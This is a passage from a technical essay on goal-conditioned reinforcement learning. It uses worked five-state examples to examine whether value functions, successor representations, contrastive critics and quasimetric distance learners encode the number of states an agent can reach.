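M(s) = (1/n) × the sum of φ(s)·ψ(g) over all n goals = φ(s)·ψ̄,

where ψ̄ is the mean of the goal embeddings. The total is therefore a linear readout of the state embedding, with weights that an experimenter can calculate without training a probe. This holds however many dimensions the embeddings have. If the learned values are wrong, the readout gives the average of the wrong values.

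The guarantee doesn't establish whether what the agent learned about reachability is in its state embeddings or its goal embeddings. The same five-state table allows two extreme solutions. In the first, φ(s) is the state's whole row of the table, and ψ(g) picks out one entry. The mean goal embedding is then 0.2 in every position, so the readout averages the row. In the second, φ(s) has a 1 in the state's own position and 0 elsewhere, and ψ(g) is the goal's column. The mean goal embedding is then (0.884, 0.2, 0.56, 0.542, 0.542), which already contains each state's average, so the readout only selects the state's entry. Both networks give identical values and behave identically, but in the second, everything the agent learned about reachability is in the goal embeddings, and φ(s) only identifies the state.

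The dot product also rules out a clean test of whether the agent uses the total. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), which builds on this design, proves that the gradient of V(s,g) with respect to the state embedding is the goal embedding. An edit to φ(s) therefore leaves the value of goal g unchanged only if it is at right angles to ψ(g). If an edit is at right angles to every goal embedding, it is also at right angles to their mean, ψ̄, so it can't change the total. An experimenter could raise the total while keeping the separate values fixed only if another part of the network had computed φ(s)·ψ̄ and stored the result.

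Many networks don't have the guarantee in the first place. A common change is to pass the dot product through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Take two goals and three states, with these scores before the sigmoid:

| State | Score for goal 1 | Score for goal 2 | Average value after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −6 | 0.44 |
| y | −6 | 2 | 0.44 |
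| z | −2 | −2 | 0.12 |

The scores of z lie halfway between those of x and y. A linear readout of the scores that gives 0.44 for both x and y must also give 0.44 for z, but the true average is 0.12. Schaul and colleagues' experiment on learning directly from experience has a similar problem because, for stability, they replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings, which is also nonlinear.

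If a network takes state and goal as one joined input, its activity depends on both from the first layer on, so it has no state embedding from which to read the total. In a single run at H with the goal A, the network only needs to compute how far away A is.

*Bilinear value networks* (2022) reports that most multi-goal algorithms use a single network with joined inputs, because a plain dot product restricts the value functions that the network can express. Its alternative keeps the dot product but lets the goal embedding depend on the state as well, so there is no fixed mean goal embedding and the guarantee fails again. The general formula in *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) also lets the goal's weights depend on the state, but the implementation computes them from the goal alone, which restores the linear readout for any fixed action.

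A probe could still succeed on these networks, because a nonlinear function can be nearly linear over the states an agent visits, and an earlier layer might encode the total for some other reason. But the architecture doesn't guarantee success, so a good probe result would be a finding about training.

### What a small embedding keeps

A network with fewer embedding dimensions than states usually can't store the table exactly. The five-state table needs five dimensions, so a smaller network has to approximate it, but the approximation preserves the averages rather well.

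The *singular value decomposition* gives the approximation with the smallest squared error. It writes the table as a sum of simpler tables, most important first, each made by multiplying one number per state by one number per goal. The state numbers in the first simpler table form the leading singular vector. If the original table has no negative entries, this vector can be chosen to have none either, because replacing all the state and goal numbers with their absolute values would give an approximation at least as good.

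| State | Row average | Row average, scaled so that S = 1 | Leading vector, scaled so that S = 1 | Row average from the best two-dimensional approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.884 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| H | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| A, B | 0.542 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The leading vector puts the states in the same order as mean reachability but spaces them differently. It is a weighted average of the same rows, with weights of about 0.30, 0.30, 1, 0.95 and 0.95 on the goals S, D, H, A and B, so goals that many states can reach count for more. H scores high because it can reach all three heavily weighted goals, while D scores low because it can reach only itself, which has a low weight. Adding a second dimension, which mainly separates S and D from the rest, brings every row average to within 0.03 of its true value.

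So pressure to compress may lead a network to keep a quantity like the total, even though it wasn't explicitly trained to do so. I would not rely on this too heavily, because the resemblance can fail.

Suppose there are two sealed rooms, one with ten cells and one with nine, and every cell is one step from every other cell in its room. With γ = 0.9, the row averages are close, at 0.48 in the larger room and 0.43 in the smaller. But the leading vector is positive in the larger room and exactly 0 in the smaller one.

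Something like this may have happened in Schaul and colleagues' four-room experiment. When they reduced the values to three dimensions, the first appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two appeared to encode which room the agent was in. The plain count is the same in every cell, but mean reachability is lower in corners because they are farther from most goals, so the first dimension looks roughly as the mathematics predicts. However, they interpreted this dimension from a coloured map and did not compare it with the row averages.

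A network trained by gradient descent also doesn't have to represent the leading vector in a single unit. Multiplying the state embeddings by an invertible matrix and the goal embeddings by the matching inverse mixes the dimensions but leaves every value unchanged. A linear probe could still recover the vector, but someone inspecting single units might not find it.

### Which goals does the average cover?

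Designers rarely use every state as a training goal equally often. Suppose D is a charging dock and half of all training goals send the robot there, while the other four states share the rest equally. The average value over training goals is then 0.5 at D and 0.125 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.35 at H, so the dead end ranks above the hub. This happens whenever D makes up more than about 41% of the goals, with the rest still shared equally.

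An experimenter who has the network can correct for this by weighting all goals equally, provided the values for rare goals are accurate. But if training led the network itself to encode an average, there would be no reason to expect equal weights. A probe trained to find mean reachability over all states could then miss the network's average, because that average weights goals differently.

Hindsight relabelling skews the goals in another way, since every relabelled goal is one that the agent reached. Averaging each row over only the goals reachable from that state gives 1 at D, 0.933 at H, 0.903 at A and B, and 0.884 at S. D ranks first because its only reachable goal is D itself, and S ranks last. The total is informative because unreachable goals have value zero, and relabelled successes never supply those zeros. They have to come from the original goals or from goals drawn at random,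 and how accurately networks learn them is an empirical question.

### Learning every goal at once

Kaelbling's all-goals updates fell out of favour because they required too much computation with large networks. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) made them practical again with a method called LEO. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, so one pass produces all the values in a row of the table. The agent can then use a single move to update its values for all the goals together.

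LEO was tested on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling every move with all 512 goals separately was 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO comes closer than the other designs to holding the total in one place. The network doesn't receive the goal as input, so its last hidden layer has to contain the information for all 512 outputs, and the total can be computed from those outputs in a few steps. But the total isn't guaranteed to be a linear function of that layer. Matthews and colleagues pass every value through a sigmoid, because the estimates often diverged without one. Computing the total also requires taking the best action's value for each goal before averaging, which is another nonlinear step.

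LEO made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than ordinary goal-conditioned agents on easy ones. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, an ordinary agent beat it overall. Matthews and colleagues think this is because the network must spread its capacity over all the goals when the agent is pursuing only one. They got their best results by pairing LEO with a second network that, unlike LEO, receives the goal. In the strongest version, the second network chooses all the actions, and LEO, which holds the full row, only helps to train it. Finding the total in LEO's activity therefore wouldn't show that the total influences behaviour.

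The sum of LEO's outputs wouldn't count reachable states either. Many different states can satisfy the same goal, and the goals are unevenly distributed. Of the 512 goals, 198 concern how many of some item the agent is carrying. Wood accounts for 27 goals and reaching the dungeon's levels for nine, so a forest could easily have a higher sum than a staircase to a new level.

A low value can also mean that the agent hasn't learned to reach a goal that is possible. After a billion steps on the simpler game, one of the paired agents still had a success rate of 0.00 at making an iron pickaxe, although the rules allow it. An output trained on no successes learns a value near 0, just as it would if the goal were impossible. The total computed from such a network therefore measures what the agent has learned to reach, which may be much less than what it could reach.

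## Do successor representations count reachable states?

A successor representation records how often an agent can expect to visit each state if it keeps following one policy. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) introduces it as a way to quantify reachability, which is reasonable for a single pair of states. But the expected visits from any starting state add up to the same total whether the agent can reach one state or a thousand. To recover the number of reachable states, the agent has to learn about many policies and take the best one for each goal.

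### Expected visits under one policy

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. According to *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019), he argued that the distance between two states should reflect how similar the agent's future paths from them are. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be close on a map, but the agent's paths from them may be very different.

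Write SR(s,j) for the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the agent starts at s. A visit after t steps counts γ^t, and being at j already counts 1. If the matrix P holds the policy's one-step transition probabilities, then P² holds the two-step probabilities, and so on, so

SR = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^−1,

where I is the identity matrix. The agent doesn't need to know P. After a move from s to s′, it updates every entry j in row s:

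SR(s,j) ← SR(s,j) + η[1(s=j) + γSR(s′,j) − SR(s,j)],

where η is the step size and 1(s=j) is 1 if s is j and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary value learning with visits to j as the reward. Once the agent has the table, it can find the policy's value for any reward function by multiplying each state's reward by its expected visits and adding up.

In the five-state example, suppose the agent steps from S to H, goes from H to A or B with equal probability, and returns to H from either. At D it can only stay. With γ = 0.9, the successor representation is as follows (the last column is discussed below).

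| From | S | D | H | A | B | Total | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 10 | 3.47 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 10 | 2.77 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 3.13 | 2.13 | 10 | 2.85 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 2.13 | 3.13 | 10 | 2.85 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The entry from S to D is 0 even though D is one step away, because the agent never goes there under this policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example of how entries depend on the policy. In its maze, the entry for one pair of states is 0.16 when the agent moves at random and 0.66 when it follows the best route to a goal.

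### Why every row has the same total

The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so step t adds γ^t to the row's sum. Every row therefore sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent stuck at D makes all of these discounted visits to one state, while an agent starting at H spreads the same total over three.

A row's total can vary if episodes end. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set the rows of P for terminal states to zero, so visits stop there. If D ended the episode, its row would add up to 1. But the total then measures how long the agent is expected to keep going. An agent that waited at H forever would still have a total of 10.

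A probe could still recover the number of reachable states from these rows, with weights of 2.3 on S, 0.1 on D and 0.3 on each of the other states. But this is weak evidence, because a probe with the right weights could produce any five numbers from these rows, just as it could from an input with one unit per state.

### What does vary between rows

Rows differ in how widely they spread visits across states. Dividing a row by its total gives a probability distribution, and the exponential of that distribution's entropy is an effective number of states. This number equals k if the agent divides its visits equally among k states. In the table it is 2.77 at H and 1 at D, so it looks like a graded count of options.

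But the spread depends on the policy. If the agent stayed at H forever, the effective number at H would be 1, the same as at D, even though A and B would still be one step away. If the policy stepped from S to D instead of H, the effective number at S would fall to 1.38, even though the agent could still reach every state from S.

*A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) modifies the successor representation to count only the first visit to each state. Each entry is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the policy first reaches that state, so repeated visits to D add nothing. Under the policy in the table, the row totals are 2.51 at H and 1 at D.

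This is the formula for discounted reachability, but with one fixed policy instead of the best policy for each goal. Its total is a discounted count of the states the agent *will* visit, so it also falls to 1 if the agent's policy is to stay at H. The true discounted sum at H is 2.8.

The columns of the ordinary successor representation also have different totals. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (Yu, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) points out that a column's total measures how accessible a state is from everywhere else. In the example, the total is 19.5 for H, 10 for D, 9.8 for A and B, and 1 for S. S has the most options but the lowest total, because the agent can't return to it.

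### How many policies bring the options back

If an agent has a successor representation for every policy, it can find the largest entry for each goal across all policies. In the five-state example, the best policy for a goal goes straight there and stays, so the largest entry is ten times the goal's discounted reachability. These entries add up to 28 from H (10 for H and 9 each for A and B), 44.2 from S, and 10 from D. The sums are proportional to mean reachability.

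As with the row averages of a value function, the agent has to choose a policy for each goal before adding. If it adds up each policy's row first and then takes the largest total, it gets 10 every time.

In large worlds an agent can't keep a column for every state. *Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the states with a shorter list of features, such as how close the agent is to each of several landmarks. The agent learns the expected discounted sum of each feature under a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the sum of the successor features with the same weights.

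Barreto and colleagues combined this with *generalised policy improvement*. The agent keeps successor features for several policies. When it gets a new reward function, it works out the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy does at least as well as each stored one.

It can do much better. Suppose an agent at H has stored two policies, one that goes to A and stays there and one that goes to B and stays there. Its new goal is to be at H. Both stored policies leave H at once, so each is worth 1. Staying for one step before following a stored policy is worth 1.9, while leaving is worth at most 1.81. The agent therefore stays, and because it makes the same comparison at every step, it collects 10.

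The stored values still understate the agent's options. With this two-policy library, the largest entries from H are 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 19 instead of 28. As with LEO, the total measures only what the agent has learned to do.

### Norms and visit counts

Researchers often summarise a row of the successor representation by its *norm*, a measure of the row's size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which here is the row total. It is the same for every state once learning has finished, but it varies a lot during learning. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2020) uses this variation to guide exploration.

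Adding up the learning rule over all j shows how the total T(s) changes:

T(s) ← T(s) + η[1 + γT(s′) − T(s)].

The agent is in effect learning the value of a reward of 1 at every step. Its estimates usually start at 0 and rise towards 10, so a state's total is low if the agent has rarely been there. With η = 0.1, the total at the dead end D is 0.96 after ten updates and 6.3 after a hundred. The total at the hub H is only 0.1 after one update if its neighbours are still at 0. After a hundred updates at D and one at H, D's norm is about sixty times H's.

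Machado and colleagues rewarded agents with the inverse of the norm, which encouraged them to visit unfamiliar states. They also proved a bound linking visit counts to the norm of a modified successor representation, in which each state has one extra, imaginary transition that leads nowhere. The bound is loose when γ is high. At γ = 0.9, it allows the norm a range of 8.1, when the norm can't exceed 10 anyway. Their measurements are more persuasive, since the norms in a six-state test world grew with the number of visits.

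They tested the bonus in RiverSwim and SixArms, two small worlds where an agent easily finds a small reward but may never find the larger ones. The baseline was Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm. Tse and colleagues later repeated the comparison and included another bonus, based on the *default representation*, which weights paths between states by the rewards along them. The table gives average total reward over 100 runs, in thousands, with the reported 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

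| World and study | Sarsa | With successor norm | With default-representation norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, Machado and colleagues | 25 (0.2) | 1,214 (540) | – |
| RiverSwim, Tse and colleagues | 25 (0.8) | 1,206 (566) | 2,964 (252) |
| SixArms, Machado and colleagues | 248 (5) | 1,053 (2,312) | – |
| SixArms, Tse and colleagues | 265 (157) | 1,066 (2,708) | 3,518 (4,571) |

The RiverSwim improvement is large and consistent across the two studies. The SixArms averages are higher too, but their intervals are wider than the averages. The bonus also helped Machado and colleagues' neural network agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, where it averaged 1,395 points with the bonus and 399 without it.

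How well a norm helps an agent explore doesn't show how closely it measures options, because a closer measure doesn't always help more. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent scored 1.55 million in RiverSwim with the total of first visits as its bonus, and 1.20 million with the successor norm. But when Yu and colleagues tried both bonuses in four gridworlds without rewards, the agent with the first-visit bonus covered the grid about as fast as one moving at random. The agent with the successor norm failed to visit half the cells within 8,000 steps in three of the four. Yu and colleagues' own bonus penalises moves to states with high column totals, and the agent using it was the fastest in all four.

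In a partly trained agent, a norm that tracks visit counts could be mistaken for a measure of options. Agents pass through hubs and doorways often, so these states can have both high visit counts and high mean reachability. The norm could then correlate strongly with mean reachability, but the correlation could disappear with more training. Comparing the norm with visit counts would help researchers catch this mistake.

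The choice of norm can also mislead. The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, still varies after training because it is larger when visits are concentrated. It is 6.24 at H and 10 at D, so the dead end looks more open than the hub. With successor features, even the ℓ1 norm can vary after training, because it depends on how large the feature values are in the states the agent visits. Machado and colleagues scaled their non-negative features to add up to 1 in every state, which makes the ℓ1 norm after training constant again.

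### Contrastive critics

Many recent goal-conditioned agents learn from comparisons instead of a table of visits. A *contrastive critic* sees a state, an action and a possible future state, and learns to tell futures that really followed from futures drawn at random from the data. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, describe what a perfect critic learns from this. It is the ratio

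p(g | s,a)/p(g),

where p(g | s,a) is the probability that a randomly timed future state is g, and p(g) is how common g is in the data. A ratio of 5 means that the agent is five times as likely to turn up at g after this state and action as it is in general.

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) shows that, when states can be listed in a table, the update for the successor representation is a special case of the paper's contrastive update. The successor update uses every state for comparison instead of a random sample.

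The average of the ratio p(g | s,a)/p(g) over goals drawn from the data is therefore constant again. It equals 1 for every state and action. The average is the sum of p(g) × p(g | s,a)/p(g), where p(g) cancels to leave the sum of p(g | s,a), and the probabilities of all possible futures must add up to 1.

If every goal has the same weight, the average varies between states, but it still ranks the dead end, D, above the hub, H. Suppose the data come from the policy in the table, with equally many starts in each of the five states. D accounts for 20% of the data, so the ratio from D to itself is 5 and the average over the five goals is 1. From H, the ratios are 1.35 for H and 1.21 each for A and B, so the average over the five goals is 0.76.

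The average is even less certain when the critic is trained with InfoNCE, a common loss. InfoNCE trains the critic only to rank possible futures correctly for a given state and action, so multiplying all of that pair's ratios by the same number doesn't change the loss. Nakamura and colleagues' formula includes an arbitrary factor c(s,a) for this reason. If a critic's average differed between two states, this factor alone might explain the difference.

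The average could reflect the agent's options if each ratio in a row described a different policy, the one that pursues that ratio's goal. But if training pools all the agent's trajectories and the critic isn't given the goal the agent was pursuing, it learns a single distribution over future states, whose probabilities add up to 1. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that the critic's only examples of success are states the agent visited, so its estimates can be badly wrong for goals that the agent could reach but rarely does.

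### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, built a method that learns about a whole family of policies. Each policy has a label z, which is a list of numbers. A *forward* network turns a state, an action and z into a list F(s,a,z), and a *backward* network turns a possible future state into a list B(g). Training makes their dot product approximate

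F(s,a,z)·B(g) ≈ (expected visits to g under policy z)/ρ(g),

where ρ(g) is how common g is in the training data. The policy with label z always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. To reach a goal g, the agent sets z to B(g). Touati and Ollivier prove that with perfect training this policy is optimal, and that other rewards have suitable labels too.

The previous section showed that a dot product makes the average over goals a linear readout of the state embedding. Likewise, for any fixed z, the average of F(s,a,z)·B(g) over the training data is F(s,a,z)·B̄, where B̄ is the mean backward embedding. But here, with perfect training, the average equals 10 everywhere, so any variation between states would reflect training error.

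To recover the options, the experimenter has to change z along with the goal. For each goal g, they set z to B(g), run the forward network and take the best action's value, then average the results over the training data. A perfect network would give 28 at H and 10 at D. The experimenter can therefore compute the total from a forward-backward agent, but, as with a UVFA, they have to query the network once for every goal.

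The total may not be accurate. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, the errors in optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Training is also circular, because the policies depend on the forward network, which has to predict those policies' visits. Zheng and colleagues couldn't establish that this process converges.

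To fix this, they learn expected visits for one fixed behaviour policy, then improve on that policy once when a reward arrives. This made errors 100,000 times smaller than with the original method in small test worlds, and raised performance on new rewards by an average of 24% across ten control tasks.

This simplification removes most of the information about options. Suppose the agent can choose its first action separately for each goal but must then follow the fixed policy in the table. The best entries add up to 19.9 at S, 11.4 at H, 10.7 at A and B, and 10 at D. This ranks the states in the same order as mean reachability, but H is barely ahead of D, whereas their totals are 28 and 10 when the agent can choose every action. An agent can therefore perform well on new rewards without a representation from which the full total can be computed.

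### Representations from skill learning

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn skills by maximizing empowerment. Such an agent has a second network, the *discriminator*, which takes the starting state and a later state as input and predicts which skill the agent was using. The discriminator encodes the starting state with a forward representation and the later state with a backward representation.

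Two states have the same backward representation if the same policies reach them in the same proportions from every starting point. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which states have similar backward representations when similar sets of policies reach them. The approximate version requires the discriminator's predictions to change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the representation changes. The comparison uses each policy's share of the visits to a state, so it ignores how often the agent gets there overall. If every policy visits one state a tenth as often as another, the two states still have the same backward representation.

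Forward representations are more likely to capture an agent's options. Suppose two states differ only in whether a nearby door is locked or open. If chance decides which, the agent reaches both states in the same ways, so their backward representations match. But the agent can reach more states when the door is open, so their forward representations differ. Many existing methods use the same representation for both directions. In a small test world, forcing the discriminator to use a single representation cut empowerment at the starting state from 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, to 0.

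A difference between two forward representations doesn't show that either encodes *how much* the agent can do. We can compute a kind of total, empowerment, from the discriminator by taking the logarithm of how much seeing the later state improves its guesses, and averaging over skills and outcomes. But that averaging is a separate calculation that we still have to do.

These representations do have one clear advantage over successor representations. Suppose the same outcomes are available in two states, but two buttons are swapped. An agent that presses the same button in both states will visit different places, so the states' successor representations will differ. With skill learning, the agent learns to press whichever button has the intended effect, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the states' forward representations are then the same.

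They prove a similar result for noise that the agent can't control and that doesn't affect what it can do, such as a flickering light. At least one set of skills that maximizes empowerment doesn't depend on the noise. The representations don't depend on it either, provided that the noise can get from any value to any other, the agent uses the simplest of its equally good policies, and the representations keep only the information that helps identify the skill.

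To test this, they added noise to a simulated maze, a walking robot and a kitchen that the agent sees as pixels. They varied one input at a time and measured how much the learned representation changed. The inputs that mattered for control changed it roughly 1,000 or more times as much as the noise did, even though the training didn't explicitly penalise unnecessary information.

This partly solves the earlier problem of what counts as a different state. If a light in the five-state world flickered between ten colours, the number of reachable states would rise from 3 to 30 at H and from 1 to 10 at D. With a representation that ignored the light, the counts could return to 3 and 1. But the picture that split A into ten states would still inflate the count, because the agent can choose which of the ten to enter, so there is reason for the representation to distinguish them.

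## How do learned distances represent what is near, far or out of reach?

A *temporal distance* measures how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, and some goal-conditioned agents learn these distances instead of values. In a world without randomness, each can be calculated from the other, because a distance of N steps corresponds to a discounted reachability of γ^N. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses the same conversion in random worlds, defining the distance as the base-γ logarithm of the optimal value.

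An unreachable goal has a value of 0 but an infinite distance. A network that learns distances has to output a finite number for such a goal, and that number depends on the training method.

### One-way steps

These are the distances in the five-state example:

| From | to S | to D | to H | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| H | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
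| B | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The table is a *quasimetric*. Its distances are never negative, each state is at distance 0 from itself, and the triangle inequality holds:

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z).

A quasimetric is like an ordinary distance, except that the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016) allows infinite distances and notes that the quasimetrics on a finite set are exactly the shortest-path distances of directed graphs, which are points joined by one-way links.

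The triangle inequality holds for shortest routes because going through y is only one of the ways to get from x to z. It can fail for an agent that chooses badly. Suppose an agent goes from S to H in one step when its goal is H, and from H to A in one step when its goal is A, but stays at S if its goal is A. Its distance is then 1 from S to H, 1 from H to A, and infinity from S to A. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimal goal-reaching costs always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some world.

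A symmetric distance can't represent this table, because the distance from S to H is 1 and the distance from H to S is infinite. The largest symmetric distance that gives every possible step a length of at most 1 also gets other pairs wrong. D and H are each one step from S, so it puts them at most two steps apart, although the agent can't get from either to the other. Every state appears to be within three steps of every other. Mean reachability is then 0.90 for H, 0.88 for S and 0.83 for D, so the dead end looks almost as open as the hub.

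*State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a symmetric distance to approximate the fewest actions needed to get from one state to another, and listed the symmetry as a limitation. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) replaced it with several kinds of quasimetric, a distance that can differ depending on the direction of travel.

Closeness inside a network needn't match temporal distance either. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict the result of an action. They prove that two world models can both predict perfectly but differ in which of two goals is closer by straight-line distance in their internal spaces. In a test with two rooms joined by a doorway, they ran a standard planner on 100-step tasks. With one world model, the planner succeeded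 in 13% of tasks using straight-line distance and 73% using a learned temporal distance. With another, the rates were 52% and 49%, so learning the distance doesn't always help.

### Pushing states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, uses a network whose design guarantees the triangle inequality. The design comes from Wang and Isola's *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022). The network gives each state a grid of numbers. Wherever the goal's number is larger than the starting state's, the network marks the interval between the two numbers. The distance depends on how much length the marked intervals cover in each row. For any states x, y and z, the intervals from x to y and from y to z together cover every interval from x to z, so a detour through y can never be shorter than the direct distance. Where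 the goal's number is smaller, the network marks nothing, so the distance from x to z can differ from the distance from z to x.

Training then maximizes the average distance between random pairs of states, under the constraint that for every recorded move from s to s′, d(s,s′) is no greater than the length assigned to that move, which is 1 here.

In the five-state example, the recorded moves from S to H and from H to A limit each of those distances to at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from S to A can be at most 2, and training increases it until it reaches 2. Every pair can reach its shortest-path distance because these distances satisfy all the constraints at once. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut, when the distance between the objects equals the length of that chain.

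The method was tested on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The method learned from the moves of a car that acted at random, with the car's positions and velocities divided into a 160 × 160 grid of states. A score of 100 means it performed as well as a planner given all the rules.

| Method, trained for many goals | Reach the hilltop | Reach nine assorted states |
|---|---|---|
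| Quasimetric reinforcement learning | 96 | 86 |
| Same objective, symmetric distance | 96 | 73 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89 | 22 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network | 96 | 86 |

The symmetric distance did as well as the quasimetric when the goal was the hilltop, so testing only that goal would not have revealed the symmetric distance's weakness. Q-learning with a quasimetric network did just as well as the new objective, so most of the improvement over ordinary Q-learning came from the network. On harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, however, agents that combined Q-learning with quasimetric networks were among the worst.

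### When outcomes are random

The proof that this training recovers shortest paths assumes a world without randomness. Suppose S also had a button that takes the agent to A with probability 0.1 and to D otherwise. If the recordings include one press that led to A, the constraint forces the distance from S to A down to 1. But pressing the button gives a discounted reachability of only 0.09, compared with 0.81 for walking through H. A count based on such distances would include every state the agent has any chance of reaching.

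The expected number of steps is no better, because any chance of never arriving makes it infinite.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, start instead from a contrastive critic, which estimates how much more likely a future state is after a given state than in the data generally. They work with the logarithm of that ratio, f(s,g), and take f(g,g) − f(s,g). How common g is in the data affects both terms equally, so it cancels. What remains is the *successor distance*,

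log(expected visits to g from g / expected visits to g from s).

Under the policy from the previous section, the agent goes from S to H and then alternates between H and a random choice of A or B. The expected discounted visits to A are 3.13 starting from A and 2.13 starting from S. Their ratio is 0.68, or 0.9^3.65, so A is 3.65 steps from S under this policy. Once the agent arrives at A, its future is the same as if it had started there, so dividing by the visits from A removes the repeat visits and leaves only the discount for the first arrival.

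For settings where an agent chooses its actions, Myers and colleagues define the successor distance as the smallest value over all policies. This equals the negative logarithm of discounted reachability, R(s;g). When γ = 0.9, each step adds −log 0.9, or about 0.105, to the distance. The triangle inequality holds even with randomness, because an agent can always go to y first and then to z, so R(x;z) ≥ R(x;y) × R(y;z).

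In a simple navigation task where the agent had to combine parts of different recordings, Myers and colleagues' method reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the largest maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with varied recordings, the better of the method's two versions succeeded in 74.5% of attempts, compared with 51.5% for quasimetric reinforcement learning and 54.1% for a contrastive critic without the quasimetric.

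But the triangle inequality can't turn one policy's distances into the best distances, because a fixed policy's successor distances already obey it. Under the policy above, H is 1 step from S and A is 2.65 steps from H. These add up to exactly 3.65, the policy's distance from S to A, so the inequality doesn't require lowering that distance to the best value of 2.

### From one policy's distances to the best ones

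*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls its solution *temporal metric distillation*. The method treats "at H, having chosen to go to A" as another point in the space and adds two rules.

One rule sets the distance from every state to each of its possible choices to 0, because choosing takes no time. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a state to a goal then can't exceed the distance from its best choice to that goal. The distance from H to A falls from 2.65 to 1, and the distance from S to A falls to 2.

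The other rule handles chance by requiring discounted reachability after a choice to equal γ times its average over the possible next states, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Pressing the button at S gets a value of 0.09, which corresponds to about 22.9 steps, and walking through H remains the better route. Myers and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal successor distance if the recorded policy covers all states and actions.

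They tested it on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from fixed recordings. In a maze with random teleporters, a four-legged robot succeeded in 49.6% of attempts with the new method, 2.3% with quasimetric reinforcement learning and 0.2% with their own 2024 method. But in another teleporter maze, where a simple moving point had to combine short recordings, the new method succeeded in 29.3% of attempts, well below the 44.4% for a method that uses no quasimetric.

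*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method meant to spread information about distant goals faster. The method often compares a state with a waypoint several steps later in the same recording, rather than only with the next state. If the waypoint is k steps ahead, the discounted reachability of a goal from the current state should match γ^k times its discounted reachability from the waypoint.

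This method averaged a 36.3% success rate over 19 OGBench datasets, compared with 13.0% for temporal metric distillation and 9.8% for quasimetric reinforcement learning. On a real robot arm, it moved four objects in sequence in 2 of 15 trials, although its training recordings showed only single tasks. The three other methods never completed the sequence.

The most recent method, *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026), starts with the set of changes in position that a robot can make within a short time. A car can't move directly sideways, but by combining turns with forward and backward moves it can end up slightly to one side. The method requires that the change that most reduces the distance to the goal reduce it by exactly the elapsed time, using a linear approximation of the distance over this short range. An earlier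 method, *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also constrains the slope of the distance, but assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction.

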